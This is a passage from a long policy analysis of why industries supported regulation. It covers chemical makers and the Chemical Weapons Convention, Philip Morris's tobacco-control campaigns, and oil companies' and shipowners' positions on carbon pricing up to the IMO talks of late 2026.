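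Biological plants are also harder to inspect without exposing secrets. Inspectors under the chemical treaty can ignore small producers because a militarily useful stock of most chemical weapons weighs many tonnes. A laboratory can grow a large quantity of bacteria from a tiny culture, so inspectors would learn much less from the amount on site. The microbe a company uses to make a drug may be the trade secret, and an inspector's sample could expose it. According to Dando and Whitby (2025), Mahley later called the chemical treaty "a second albatross around the neck" of the biological talks because so many people treated it as a model.

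These obstacles may not have been decisive. In a joint paper, FAS and PhRMA, the drug companies' association, suggested that negotiators could adopt the chemical treaty's rules on access if they allowed for the differences between the two fields. In 2004, three years after the protocol collapsed, the Washington think tank CSIS brought together more than a dozen senior scientists and managers from the drug industry to plan trial inspections of biological sites, using the chemical industry as their example. The chemical companies had done this work before their treaty was finished.

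The two industries also faced different consequences if they refused. Drug companies had no equivalent of Agent Orange damaging their reputation. Once the United States rejected the biological protocol, there was no treaty for American companies to be left out of. In 1997, by contrast, American chemical companies would have faced trade restrictions under a treaty that was coming into force anyway.

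The threat to trade secrets probably explains most of the difference. Drug companies supported the treaty that largely spared their plants from inspection and resisted the one that did not. But chemical companies had trade secrets too, and concern for their reputation gave them a reason to look for ways to protect those secrets instead of opposing inspections.

### What moved the chemical companies

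The cost of compliance cannot explain why the chemical industry changed sides, since it opposed the treaty that would have cost it little and supported the one with paperwork and inspections. The Office of Technology Assessment gives three reasons for the CMA's decision in 1978:

- Its members no longer made chemical weapons, so they had no sales to lose.
- They expected to get a better treaty by taking part in the negotiations than by waiting for the result.
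- Supporting a ban would improve the industry's image, and opposing one would badly damage it.

The second reason suggests that the companies were partly making the best of something they expected to happen anyway. But a company that only wanted to limit the damage would probably not have proposed wider inspections, as the CMA did in 1991. Concern for reputation explains that proposal better, because one manufacturer that supplied a weapons programme could disgrace the whole industry, and no company could prevent that by itself.

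The threat to exports came too late to explain why the CMA first supported a ban. By 1997 the association had supported one for almost two decades, and American negotiators, not the companies, had insisted on the trade restrictions. But the threat does help explain why the association lobbied so hard for ratification.

Opponents suspected another commercial motive. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* suggested that the CMA wanted to sell more dangerous chemicals to countries such as Iran. Webber called such charges shameful and said the industry had long supported strict American export controls. The suspicion had some basis. The Office of Technology Assessment expected the treaty to lead eventually to looser controls on trade with some members, and said this gave the industry "a strong incentive" to support it. But that benefit was distant and uncertain, and the Clinton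 administration told the Senate that the treaty would not require it to relax controls on Iran or Libya.

### Who gained and who paid

Senator Jesse Helms argued that the Chemical Manufacturers Association spoke for 191 companies, while the Chemical Weapons Convention would affect at least 3,000. He quoted Donald Rumsfeld, a former defence secretary, who said that large companies' skill in dealing with bureaucracies acted as "a sort of barrier to entry" against smaller ones. This entrenchment argument is partly right. The Office of Technology Assessment found that the reporting rules would add only slightly to large firms' paperwork but would be a proportionately greater burden on small firms.

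But the treaty's thresholds kept that burden low. Senator Joseph Biden said about 2,000 American companies would have any duties under it, and 90% of them would only have to fill in a short form. About 200 sites faced both reporting and inspection, and most of these belonged to CMA members, so the treaty's champions accepted the heaviest duties themselves. An association of more than 260 mostly small chemical companies also supported ratification, and the National Federation of Independent Business said it did not expect the treaty to affect its members.

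A small company that depends on a few processes could still lose more from a single inspection than Dow could. Ralph Johnson of Dixie Chemical, a Texas firm, worried that a visitor could copy its processes just by seeing how it ran the plant. But Biden put the limit for plants like Dixie's at 20 inspections a year nationwide. Spread evenly over 2,000 companies, that gives each a 1% chance of being inspected in a given year.

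The large companies gained mainly by keeping their export markets and improving their reputation. The treaty also placed some of their obligations on foreign competitors. Webber told senators that it would apply American "high standards to other nations". This resembles standard export, except that the inspections were new for American companies too.

### Whether the danger fell

By 2023 treaty members had destroyed all 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents that eight countries had declared, according to NACWC, India's national authority for the treaty. They had also demolished 74 of the 97 declared weapons factories and converted the rest to peaceful uses. This greatly reduced the danger, but the weapons belonged to governments. The chemical companies contributed indirectly, by making the inspection system workable and helping to win the vote in the Senate.

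The effect of inspecting civilian plants is harder to measure, because when inspectors find nothing wrong, they may have deterred a violation or no one may have planned one. The OPCW had completed 3,000 of these inspections by August 2015, according to Diplomat Magazine (2015). It carried out 200 more in 2025, in 39 countries, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). Of these, 130 were at plants outside the three schedules, the sort of ordinary factory that the industry in 1991 had wanted the treaty to cover.

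Governments have continued to use chemical weapons. Syria joined the treaty in 2013 and inspectors verified the destruction of its declared stockpile the following year, but President Assad went on using chemical weapons (Koblentz, *Chemical Security Is National Security*, 2026). OPCW investigators concluded in January 2026 that a Syrian military helicopter had dropped a gas cylinder on a cave system in 2016, injuring 35 people. After Assad's fall, inspectors gained better access and found weapons his government had never declared. In August 2026 they verified the destruction of 42 undeclared bombs (Asharq Al-Awsat, *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons*, 2026).

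There is also evidence of chemical weapons use outside Syria. OPCW experts found CS, a riot-control gas that the treaty bans as a method of warfare, in samples from battlefields in Ukraine. Five European governments concluded in February 2026 that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had been poisoned with epibatidine, a toxin that laboratories can synthesise.

Routine visits to declared civilian plants help guard against the diversion of commercial chemicals. They are poorly suited to stopping a government that hides its weapons or is willing to break the treaty openly. They are also becoming harder to carry out. The OPCW planned 210 industry inspections for 2026 but warned in March that security problems and rising travel costs might prevent it from completing them. By October, according to Koblentz, the United States had halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

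## Philip Morris and tobacco control

The chemical companies that campaigned against chemical weapons no longer made them, but Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro, still sold cigarettes, and any rule that reduced smoking would reduce its sales. It nevertheless ran two campaigns that looked like support for regulation. Between 1999 and 2001 it worked with two competitors on worldwide marketing standards, and from 2000 it lobbied for an American law that would put cigarettes under a federal regulator. A 1998 settlement with 46 American states forced tobacco companies to release internal documents, so researchers can compare Philip Morris's public statements with what its executives told one another.

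### A voluntary code in place of a treaty

In 1999 governments began negotiating the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control under the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency. The treaty aims to reduce the supply of tobacco and the demand for it, with measures such as taxes, warning labels and limits on advertising. Governments adopted it in 2003, and by 2023 it had 183 parties, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*.

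Tobacco companies had worked together against such measures for two decades. *Tobacco industry issues management organizations* (McDaniel, Intinarelli and Malone, 2008) describes a committee that seven chief executives set up in 1977 to agree on common positions. By 1984 it had 69 members in 57 countries. The committee at first refused to write a marketing code, partly because an agreement among competitors on advertising might break antitrust law. National associations later wrote codes in the United Arab Emirates and West Africa to prevent what they called "more dramatic bans".

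Philip Morris, British American Tobacco (BAT) and Japan Tobacco then tried the same approach worldwide. *Project Cerberus* (Mamudu, Hammond and Glantz, 2008) found that the three companies planned a global code as an alternative to the treaty. The code would concentrate on preventing youth smoking, and an independent body would audit compliance. The companies announced their International Tobacco Products Marketing Standards in September 2001, but the standards included no audit body, which left the companies to judge their own compliance.

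WHO rejected the standards within weeks. *Member states need to take action against tobacco advertising* (WHO, 2001) argued that voluntary codes had already failed in the United States, Canada and Britain, and that no advertisement can appeal to a 19-year-old without also reaching a 17-year-old. It also quoted analysts at the bank Credit Suisse First Boston, who noted that many countries already had stricter laws and suspected that the companies were trying to counter WHO's proposals. The standards might still have helped countries with no advertising law, but a treaty could change the most in those same countries, so a code that displaced it would have done them more harm than good.

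The code was only part of the campaign. *Global Health Governance and the Commercial Sector* (Weishaar, Collin and colleagues, 2012) analysed 1,366 company documents about the treaty and found that companies lobbied sympathetic governments, paid academics, and encouraged trade and economics ministries to get involved in matters that health ministries would otherwise have handled. Companies also pushed for weak national laws that would make stricter ones harder to pass, apparently with some success in Mexico and Argentina. BAT kept questioning WHO's authority to negotiate a treaty even after two legal analyses it had commissioned accepted that WHO had that authority.

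While its competitors openly opposed the treaty, Philip Morris publicly presented itself as broadly sympathetic and emphasised its "common ground" with WHO. Privately, it looked for third parties that could "be more aggressive in opposing" the treaty. Consultants had told the company that derailing the treaty was unrealistic but that it could influence the text. It is hard to find an innocent explanation for the gap between its public and private positions, although the evidence on Philip Morris is thinner than on BAT, since Weishaar and colleagues cite 28 of its documents and 84 of BAT's.

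In a 2014 internal presentation quoted in Reuters' *Inside Philip Morris’ campaign to subvert the global anti-smoking treaty*, the company said that it had supported the treaty's enactment, then called the treaty a "regulatory runaway train". But Philip Morris was recruiting opponents before the treaty had a final text, which suggests that it was not only objecting to what governments later did with it.

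By 2014 two separate companies carried the Philip Morris name. Altria, the renamed parent company, had spun off its foreign business as Philip Morris International in 2008 and kept Philip Morris USA. Philip Morris International made the 2014 presentation.

Philip Morris International championed one part of the treaty system, a protocol against smuggled and counterfeit cigarettes. About one in ten cigarettes smoked worldwide came from illicit trade, according to the company's *PMI Supports FCTC Protocol to Tackle Illicit Trade* (2018), and a legal producer stands to gain from suppressing untaxed competition. The company also had a patented tracking system to offer, Codentify, which it licensed to its main competitors for free in 2010, while governments were still negotiating, according to *Tobacco industry’s elaborate attempts to control a global track and trace system*. The protocol does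 not let governments delegate tracking to the industry, so the companies promoted Codentify through front groups that made it look independent.

### Why Philip Morris asked for an American law

In 1996 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines in the United States, claimed authority over cigarettes. Philip Morris and four other manufacturers sued, and in March 2000 the Supreme Court ruled in their favour. Shortly afterwards Philip Morris began saying publicly that it wanted regulation.

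The industry had already accepted limited FDA authority in a proposed 1997 settlement that Congress never approved, so the change was less abrupt than it looked. Still, Philip Morris began its campaign just after winning in court. DuPont had endorsed limits on CFCs when it thought American regulation was imminent. Philip Morris also considered regulation inevitable, but it had more time to choose the terms.

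In *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco*, McDaniel and Malone used about 3,000 documents, most from 2000 and 2001, to trace Philip Morris's decision to seek regulation. Before explaining its position in detail, the company commissioned 12 focus groups to find out which explanations people would believe. Participants found business reasons more plausible than moral ones. In an internal memo, the company then settled on "stability, predictability and uniformity" as core messages, along with the claim that regulation would help ensure that only informed adults chose to smoke.

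Although Philip Morris tested its public explanation on focus groups, the explanation may still have been true, since executives gave some of the same reasons in private. Publicly and privately, they said acting early was better than risking harsher rules later. They also thought the Congress of 2001, which Republicans controlled at first, was more likely than a Democratic one to pass a law they could accept.

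But inside Philip Morris, a more prominent reason was to repair its bad reputation, which was hurting its share price, political influence and staff morale. Steve Parrish, its head of corporate affairs, told the board in March 2001 that regulation was part of a plan to make it a normal, legitimate company and end its isolation. The company's polling that month suggested the plan could work. When people learned that Philip Morris supported FDA regulation, the share with an unfavourable opinion of it fell from 50% to 35%.

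Regulation could also change how people saw the product. In the company's market research, 63% of the public thought FDA regulation would lead people to believe cigarettes can be safe, according to UCSF's *Study shows Philip Morris pursued tobacco regulation to enhance its image* (2005). The company may also have had a legal motive. In *Compromise or Capitulation?* (2009), Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks quote a 1998 company paper proposing that government should keep consumers informed about the inherent risks of smoking, and they read this as an attempt to shift liability away from manufacturers.

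### What it wanted and what it got

Philip Morris called for "tough" but "reasonable" regulation. Its law firm drafted model legislation, and its public relations firm appears to have supplied Republican congressman Tom Davis with talking points and a newspaper article supporting his bill. But in June 2001, Parrish told the Washington Post that the company had "significant problems" with the bill and did not back it.

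In private, Philip Morris would not compromise on the protection it had under a 1965 federal law, which prevented states from regulating cigarette advertising and blocked some lawsuits against manufacturers. When Senate staff drafted a bill that would repeal this protection, the company's chief lobbyist told them that Philip Morris would do everything in its power to kill any bill with such a provision.

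The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act passed eight years later, in June 2009. It gave Philip Morris some of what it had asked for, but much less than all of it.

| Issue | What Philip Morris wanted around 2001 | What the 2009 law did |
|---|---|---|
| Nicotine | No power to eliminate it | Lets the FDA reduce it, but not to zero |
| Sales to adults | Respect for adults' "right" to smoke | Rules out a ban on all cigarettes |
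| Warnings | Text only, on 25% of the pack | Requires large pictures on the front and back |
| Advertising | Existing limits to protect children, but none on marketing seen mainly by adults | Brings in the FDA's 1996 limits and lets it add more |
| State powers | Keep the protection in the 1965 law | Lets states regulate advertising, but not the product itself |

The company's successes mostly protected the long-term future of the cigarette, while its defeats limited how it could sell cigarettes in the meantime. Philip Morris endorsed the law even though it revived advertising limits that the company had gone to court to stop. The company might have accepted these losses because the rest of the law was valuable enough, or because opposing a bill it had spent nine years asking for would have destroyed the reputation it was trying to build.

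### Why rivals called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act"

R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard, the next-largest cigarette makers, fought the bill. Critics called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", according to Macedoni and Weinberger's cross-industry study of lobbying. The bill could favour the market leader in three main ways.

Advertising limits make it harder to persuade smokers to change brands and harder for new brands to become known. Marlboro already had the most customers, so it gained if smokers kept buying the same cigarettes.

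Testing and reporting costs are largely fixed, so they threatened small makers of discount cigarettes much more than they threatened Reynolds or Lorillard. Reynolds and Lorillard's opposition probably had more to do with advertising and new products.

The approval rules may have mattered most. The law exempted every product on the market on 15 February 2007 from advance approval. Some products launched later could also stay, but after that a company needed the FDA's permission to introduce a new one. This protected all existing brands from future competition, and Philip Morris, as the market leader, had the most to protect, though the rules also made it harder for the company to launch new products. Glantz and colleagues argue that even a law that was perfect for public health would have helped Philip Morris by preserving the status quo.

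### The health groups' bargain

The leading American health charities knew that Philip Morris wanted a law, and some had opposed earlier drafts. In 2001 the cancer, heart and lung associations and the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids objected to a clause that would have stopped the FDA from making cigarettes unpalatable. They argued that companies could use almost any fall in smoking as evidence that an FDA rule violated the clause.

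By 2004, major health groups and Philip Morris were supporting the same bills. Givel (2005) reports that supporters said the bills would "protect kids and save lives" by letting the FDA restrict advertising, require disclosure of health risks and make tobacco products less harmful. Glantz and colleagues report that the health groups saw compromise with the industry as the only way to get Congress to grant these powers.

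Glantz and colleagues thought the groups had settled for too little, and pointed to earlier compromises that had turned out badly. The 1965 law put warnings on cigarette packs, but it also gave manufacturers a defence in court and blocked local advertising rules. In 1970 health advocates and tobacco companies agreed to take cigarette advertisements off television and radio. After that, broadcasters no longer had to carry free anti-smoking messages, which had influenced viewers more than the advertisements did. By contrast, Congress banned smoking on flights despite fierce industry opposition.

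They also argued that the groups had negotiated the main terms when Republicans seemed likely to stay in power, and failed to reopen them after the 2008 election. A federal court had found in 2006 that the companies had violated racketeering law, and an appeals court upheld the ruling weeks before the final vote. A stronger bill may therefore have been possible in 2009. But the 2004 bill had failed in the House even with Philip Morris's support, so the groups had reason to doubt that they could win without the company. The graphic warnings and new state powers also show that the groups did not simply accept the company's terms.

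### What happened after 2009

The predicted monopoly did not develop. Philip Morris USA sold about half of all American cigarettes in 2009 and somewhat less than half in 2024. This small change is consistent with the law having entrenched the company's lead, but it is weak evidence because Marlboro had already led the market for decades. The largest change in market structure came in 2015, when the parent company of R.J. Reynolds bought Lorillard, another of the law's main opponents.

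New cigarettes did become rare. The FDA didn't clear any under its main review route until 2013, and the first ones belonged to Lorillard, not Philip Morris. E-cigarettes were barely established when the law passed, and the FDA extended its rules to them only in 2016. Companies applied to sell millions of e-cigarette products, and the FDA had authorised a few dozen by mid-2025. Weak enforcement allowed many others to be sold illegally, so the approval route was a high barrier only for companies that obeyed it.

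About 42% of American adults smoked in the mid-1960s, 21% in 2009 and 11% in 2023. The decline was faster after the 2009 Tobacco Control Act than before it, but that doesn't show that the law was the cause. The federal cigarette tax rose by 62 cents a pack two months before the law passed, and many smokers later switched to e-cigarettes. Some of the law's strongest measures also had little chance to work. Other tobacco companies sued over the graphic warnings, and a court struck down the first set in 2012. Congress had exempted menthol from the ban on flavoured cigarettes, so menthol cigarettes stayed on sale.

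The effect of the international treaty is just as hard to isolate. *Impact assessment of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* found significant gains in tobacco control since the treaty came into force, especially in labelling, public education and limits on sales to minors, but these gains varied widely between countries. They are also mostly changes in policy, so they do not show how much the treaty reduced smoking.

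### Article 5.3 and its limits

Chemical companies helped write the inspection rules for chemical weapons, and industry experts sat on the panel that advised governments on replacing CFCs. Article 5.3 of the tobacco treaty, by contrast, requires governments to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's "commercial and other vested interests", in accordance with national law.

Guidelines adopted in 2008 describe the conflict between the industry and public health as "fundamental and irreconcilable". They recommend that governments limit contact with tobacco companies, disclose any meetings, and reject partnerships and non-binding agreements. A government following this advice would have to reject a voluntary code like the one the three companies proposed in 2001.

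The 2009 American law does not meet this standard. It reserves three non-voting seats on the FDA's tobacco advisory committee for manufacturers and growers, while the guidelines say that nobody employed by the industry should sit on such a body. Glantz and colleagues call this a violation of Article 5.3. The United States was not legally bound by the treaty because it had signed but not ratified it, but Glantz and colleagues worried that companies would cite the American example in other countries.

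Countries bound by the treaty have applied the article unevenly. The Examination's *How industry capture of Filipino officials helped deadlock global tobacco control negotiations* (2025) describes the industry's influence in the Philippines. In April 2024 the country's agriculture secretary and first lady attended a factory opening there with the chief executive of Philip Morris International. The treaty applies to a whole government, but an agriculture ministry also has farmers and investors to consider. Companies had recognised this during the original negotiations and tried to involve ministries other than health.

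*Looking back and planning ahead* reports that politicians in New Zealand regularly repeated tobacco industry arguments when they defended the repeal of tobacco control measures. This is weaker evidence of influence, because politicians can reach the same arguments on their own, and the paper acknowledges that the overlap may have been unintentional. The repetition also shows a limit of Article 5.3, which can restrict meetings and appointments but cannot stop politicians from using the industry's arguments.

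The article also does not stop companies from lobbying. In 2023 Philip Morris International was campaigning against tighter rules on vapes and heated tobacco before the treaty's next conference, according to the National Committee Against Smoking's *Philip Morris attacks WHO and FCTC at Conference of the Parties* (2023). Because the company sells these products as alternatives to cigarettes, it could compare itself to DuPont, which had substitutes to offer when governments restricted CFCs. But DuPont came to support a deadline for ending CFC production. Philip Morris International sought lenient rules for its newer products and still sold about 23% of the cigarettes smoked outside China in 2025, according to an estimate in Tobacco Tactics' *Philip Morris International*.

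### What the documents add

In McDaniel and Malone's account, which draws on internal documents, Philip Morris executives were mainly concerned with reputation, lawsuits and the risk of a harsher law when the company backed the American legislation. Without those documents, an observer would probably have attributed its support to entrenchment, because Philip Morris was the largest company, its main competitors opposed the law, and the approval rules protected established brands. The company must have seen these advantages too.

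The documents are clearer about the international campaign. The companies wanted the marketing standards to take the place of a binding treaty, but they failed. The standards offered the public little protection, and nobody outside the industry would have checked whether the companies complied.

The American law was a real constraint, and health groups had good reasons to want it. It probably helped to reduce smoking, though its effect is hard to separate from those of taxes and e-cigarettes. Philip Morris gained some legitimacy and a market that was harder for newcomers to enter legally, but it also accepted rules it had spent years resisting. The health groups distrusted the company's motives but could work with it because Congress, not Philip Morris, wrote the final terms and gave the FDA the power to enforce them.

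## Oil companies, shipowners and a global carbon price

Oil companies, like Philip Morris, sell a product that many governments want people to use less of. In June 2015 six European oil and gas companies nevertheless asked governments for carbon pricing, a charge on each tonne of carbon dioxide a business emits. Governments can impose the charge by taxing emissions or by making emitters buy a limited number of permits. Shipowners later asked for a carbon price on their own industry. They had to say how much they were willing to pay, because they took their proposal to a regulator that could adopt it.

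### The letter of June 2015

In 2015, BG Group, BP, Eni, Shell, Statoil and Total wrote to Christiana Figueres, the head of the UN's climate secretariat, and to Laurent Fabius, who would preside over the Paris climate conference that December. The letter, reproduced in BP's *Oil and gas majors call for carbon pricing* (2015), called on governments to introduce carbon pricing where it did not yet exist and to create an international framework that could eventually connect the national systems.

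The letter proposed no price, starting date or legal text, and named no bill that the companies supported. The recipients also had no power to grant the requests, because the climate secretariat cannot tax anyone and decisions at UN climate conferences require unanimous agreement.

The companies openly sought equal treatment. Some governments already charged them for carbon, and they wrote that their efforts would not be "commercially sustainable" unless other governments priced it "even-handedly". To that extent they were asking for standard export, since a wider carbon price would make their competitors pay a cost the companies already bore in Europe. ExxonMobil and Chevron, the two largest American oil companies, did not sign. They said they would not join a European push on global warming, according to DW.

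### How gas could gain from a price on carbon

In a second letter, to newspapers, the six companies pointed out that gas typically produces around half as much carbon dioxide as coal when power stations burn it. Suppose a coal plant emits one tonne for each megawatt-hour of electricity and a gas plant emits half a tonne. A carbon price of $40 a tonne then adds $40 to the cost of a megawatt-hour from coal and $20 to the cost of one from gas. If gas power was $10 more expensive before, it is now $10 cheaper, and gas producers can sell more gas despite the tax on it. The political scientist Amanda Kennard argues that firms support climate rules when their competitors would bear more of the cost, and gas producers competing with coal fit that description.

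The companies said they wanted no special treatment for gas, and a carbon price would not give it any, since it charges every fuel for its emissions. A high enough price would also favour wind and solar power over gas and reduce sales of petrol and diesel, which mostly do not compete with coal. So the companies' gain depended heavily on the level of the price, which their letter did not specify.

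It also depended on whether the price covered methane. Natural gas is mostly methane, a powerful greenhouse gas, and enough of it leaks from wells and pipelines that gas may be as harmful to the climate as coal. The companies wrote that they were working on this. But *Denial, Disinformation, and Doublespeak* (2024), a report by House Oversight Committee Democrats and the Senate Budget Committee, describes how BP lobbied Congress on federal methane rules in 2017 and asked agencies to reconsider or revoke them. Democratic staff wrote the report to show that the oil industry had deceived the public, so its conclusions need some caution, but it quotes internal emails that the companies handed over under subpoena.

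### BP and the Washington State fee

In November 2018 voters in Washington State decided on Initiative 1631, which would have charged large emitters $15 per tonne of carbon dioxide from 2020. The fee would have risen by $2 a year until the state met its emissions goals. BP spent nearly $13 million to defeat it, according to The Chronicle, a local newspaper. The opposition campaign raised $31.5 million, twice as much as supporters did (The Spokesman-Review's *Voters reject carbon fee in I-1631*). Associated Press (2018) reported the day after the vote that 56% of voters had rejected the fee.

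BP said it objected to the carbon fee's design. *Wash. girds for ballot brawl over carbon fee* (Sobczyk, 2018) quotes a letter to state lawmakers in which the manager of BP's Cherry Point refinery complained that the measure would exempt six of the state's ten largest stationary emitters, including a coal-fired power plant and an aluminium smelter. Supporters replied that the coal plant was due to close within a decade, and that charging some manufacturers would only drive them to places with dirtier production. They said the fee would still cover more than 80% of the state's emissions.

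BP's complaint had some merit. Washington's refineries also sell fuel to other states and abroad, where they compete with refineries that would have paid no fee. Supporters used similar reasoning to justify exempting other manufacturers. A company could therefore oppose this fee and still want the even-handed pricing that BP had asked for in 2015.

The fee would also have been expensive. Bernton (2018), in *4 oil refiners spend big to stop Initiative 1631*, calculated that BP's refinery would owe $36 million in 2020 and probably more than twice that by 2030 if its emissions did not fall. BP's contribution to the campaign equaled about four months of the first year's fees, so it would have been a good investment whatever BP thought of the exemptions.

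BP's later conduct gives its explanation some support. In early 2020 it paid for advertisements in favour of a Washington bill that would cap the state's emissions and sell permits. It also stopped fighting a separate bill on low-carbon fuels. The permit bill looked unlikely to pass that year, so supporting it carried little risk, but the legislature adopted a similar law in 2021. Joe Fitzgibbon, a Democratic legislator, wished BP had changed its position when the legislature considered carbon-pricing bills in 2009 and in 2015, the year of the companies' letter.

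BP may also have disagreed with other supporters of carbon pricing about how fast emissions should fall. It belonged to the Climate Leadership Council, an American group that campaigns for a carbon fee. When the council proposed in 2019 to halve American emissions by 2035, a BP vice-president wrote to colleagues that this "sounds pretty out there". A carbon price too low to achieve that cut would cost BP much less.

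Shell was less open about its position in Washington. Its chief executive criticised the initiative but, as Bernton reported, the company had opted out of the campaign against it. But Shell had given money to the Western States Petroleum Association, which sponsored the campaign and passed the money on to it. In an email quoted in the Democratic staff report, a Shell media manager explained that the company had wanted to remain "a global champion for a carbon price while appearing neutral" on the vote. Once the payments became public, Shell promised to contribute no more to the campaign.

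### ExxonMobil's "talking point"

ExxonMobil did not sign the 2015 letter but separately promoted a carbon tax for years. In 2021 a reporter from Unearthed, the investigative arm of Greenpeace UK, posed as a headhunter and recorded a video call with Keith McCoy, a senior ExxonMobil lobbyist. McCoy called a carbon tax "a nonstarter", according to OE Digital's *Exxon Lobbyist Duped by Greenpeace Says Climate Policy was a Ploy*. He added that "the cynical side of me" thought the company knew this, but that supporting the tax "gives us a talking point".

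ExxonMobil's chief executive, Darren Woods, apologised for the remarks and said they "in no way represent" the company's position, which included a firm commitment to carbon pricing (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *ExxonMobil CEO apologizes for lobbyist's comments on US climate legislation* (2021)). McCoy also apologised and said he was embarrassed to have fallen for Greenpeace's deception.

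The recording is weaker evidence of ExxonMobil's motives than it first appears. Axios' *Exxon lobbyists' unfiltered climate remarks caught on video by Greenpeace* (2021) noted that Greenpeace obtained it under false pretences. McCoy thought he was talking to a recruiter and may have wanted to sound shrewd. One lobbyist's cynicism also does not show why executives adopted the policy.

But McCoy was right that Congress was not close to passing a carbon tax, which meant ExxonMobil could support one without expecting to pay it. Neither Woods's denial nor the recording could settle whether that support was sincere. That would have required the company to choose between supporting and opposing a bill that might pass.

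### An industry with its own regulator

Shipowners faced a choice much closer to that one. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), a UN agency, writes rules for ships worldwide. Its main treaty on air pollution from ships binds 108 parties, whose ships make up 97% of the world's merchant fleet by tonnage. Unlike a UN climate conference, the IMO can adopt a rule by a two-thirds majority, though it prefers consensus.

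Shipping produces around 3% of global greenhouse gas emissions, and countries' pledges under the Paris climate agreement do not cover international voyages. In 2023 the IMO's members agreed that these emissions should reach net zero by or around 2050, but they did not decide how to enforce the goal.

The European Union had meanwhile begun to act alone. It makes ships that call at its ports pay for some of their emissions through its carbon market, and a separate regulation limits how much greenhouse gas their fuel may produce. Shipowners therefore had to consider a global charge alongside regional ones, and other governments could follow the EU's example.

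### The levy that shipowners proposed

The International Chamber of Shipping (ICS), a trade association whose members operate more than 80% of the world's merchant ships, wanted a levy on each tonne of ships' emissions. At the end of 2024, it joined 47 countries and the European Commission in proposing one to the IMO. By April 2025, more than 60 countries supported a levy (Gabbatiss, 2025, *Nations agree carbon-pricing system to steer shipping towards net-zero*).

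The levy's supporters disagreed about the price. ICS proposed starting at $20 a tonne, the EU wanted $100 and Pacific island states wanted at least $150. The levy on a ship that emits 30,000 tonnes a year would be $600,000 at ICS's price, $3 million at the EU's and at least $4.5 million at the islands'. The supporters also wanted a separate fuel standard with its own penalties, so the full bill would be higher.

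No competitor could escape a levy on all ships, and most cargo on long sea routes can't travel cheaply any other way, so owners can pass much of the cost to their customers. Governments also planned to spend some of the revenue making cleaner fuels affordable, which would return part of the money to shipping.

ICS also wants any IMO charge to replace regional ones. Suppose the EU charges $80 a tonne on half the emissions from a voyage between Asia and Europe, or $40 a tonne on average. Replacing this with a global levy of $20 would halve the bill on that route but add a new charge on every route outside Europe. An owner would save money only if more than half of its emissions came from voyages to or from Europe. Many owners would therefore have paid more under the levy, at least until other governments introduced regional charges of their own, so escaping the EU's charges cannot be the whole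 explanation.

The low price still looks like an attempt to pre-empt more expensive regional schemes, which a cheap global levy would have displaced. ICS may also have chosen the price to win over countries that opposed any levy. Whatever the motive, governments could see the terms of the proposal.

### How the Net-Zero Framework would charge ships

Governments dropped the universal levy in April 2025, although it probably had majority support, because its opponents would not change their position. Countries including China, Brazil and Saudi Arabia preferred credit trading, in which owners of dirtier ships buy credits from owners of cleaner ones. ICS had tentatively offered compromise wording, but the negotiators built on a proposal from Singapore instead.

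The resulting Net-Zero Framework passed by 63 votes to 16. China, India, Brazil and the EU's members supported it, while Saudi Arabia, Russia and other fossil-fuel producers voted against it. Pacific island states abstained because they wanted a stronger measure, and the United States had already withdrawn from the talks.

The framework would apply to ocean-going ships over 5,000 gross tonnage, which account for 85% of international shipping's carbon dioxide emissions, according to IMO (2025). It sets two limits on the greenhouse gases that a ship's fuel may produce for each unit of energy, counting the emissions from making the fuel as well as burning it. Owners would pay $100 for each tonne of emissions between the stricter limit and the easier one, and $380 for each tonne above the easier one. They could use credits from cleaner ships to cover the emissions charged at $380.

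Suppose a ship burns conventional fuel that produces 100 tonnes of emissions, and that its fuel is exactly as polluting as the level from which the framework measures reductions. If the owner bought no credits and prices stayed the same until 2035, the charges would be:

| | 2028 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Easier target | 4% reduction | 30% reduction |
| Stricter target | 17% reduction | 43% reduction |
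| Tonnes charged at $380 | 4 | 30 |
| Tonnes charged at $100 | 13 | 13 |
| Total charge | $2,820 | $12,700 |
| Average per tonne emitted | $28 | $127 |

In the first year this owner would pay only a little more than under ICS's proposed $20 levy, but would have a stronger incentive to cut emissions. Each of the first four tonnes avoided would save $380 under the framework, compared with $20 under the levy. By 2035 an owner who had changed nothing would pay more than four times as much as in 2028.

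Researchers at University College London expected the framework to raise $11–12 billion a year at first. The money would go into a fund to reward ships that use very clean fuels and to help developing countries. The researchers also estimated that the framework would cut shipping emissions to only 10% below their 2008 level by 2030, while the IMO's strategy calls for at least 20%.

### From approval to a new draft

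The IMO had planned to adopt the framework formally in October 2025. Before the meeting, the Trump administration threatened tariffs and sanctions against countries that supported it. Members then voted to postpone the decision for a year.

IMO member states agreed to consider new amendments at a session that ended in May 2026 (Marine Link, *IMO Progresses Net Zero Framework*, 2026). The framework was still largely intact in early September, despite pressure from the United States and several oil producers (Schuler, *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks*, 2026). But a working group met before the next full session and did not agree on a text. Several delegations there argued that the IMO's air pollution treaty does not allow mandatory payments (Ship & Bunker, *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85*, 2026).

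That session closed in London on 4 December 2026 without a vote on adoption. The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, said that forcing a decision at the expense of unity could complicate its implementation (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). Most countries still backed the framework's core design, including the two targets and the fund, as the World Resources Institute (2026) noted in *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs*.

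Governments will instead negotiate from a new, weaker outline. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) explains that the outline starts with a single target, which would split into two at an unspecified later date. It also includes an option, based on an idea from a group of countries including Saudi Arabia and Iraq, to let companies that miss their target invest in projects to clean up shipping instead of paying into the fund. A company could earn a return on that investment, so it might make money from missing its target.

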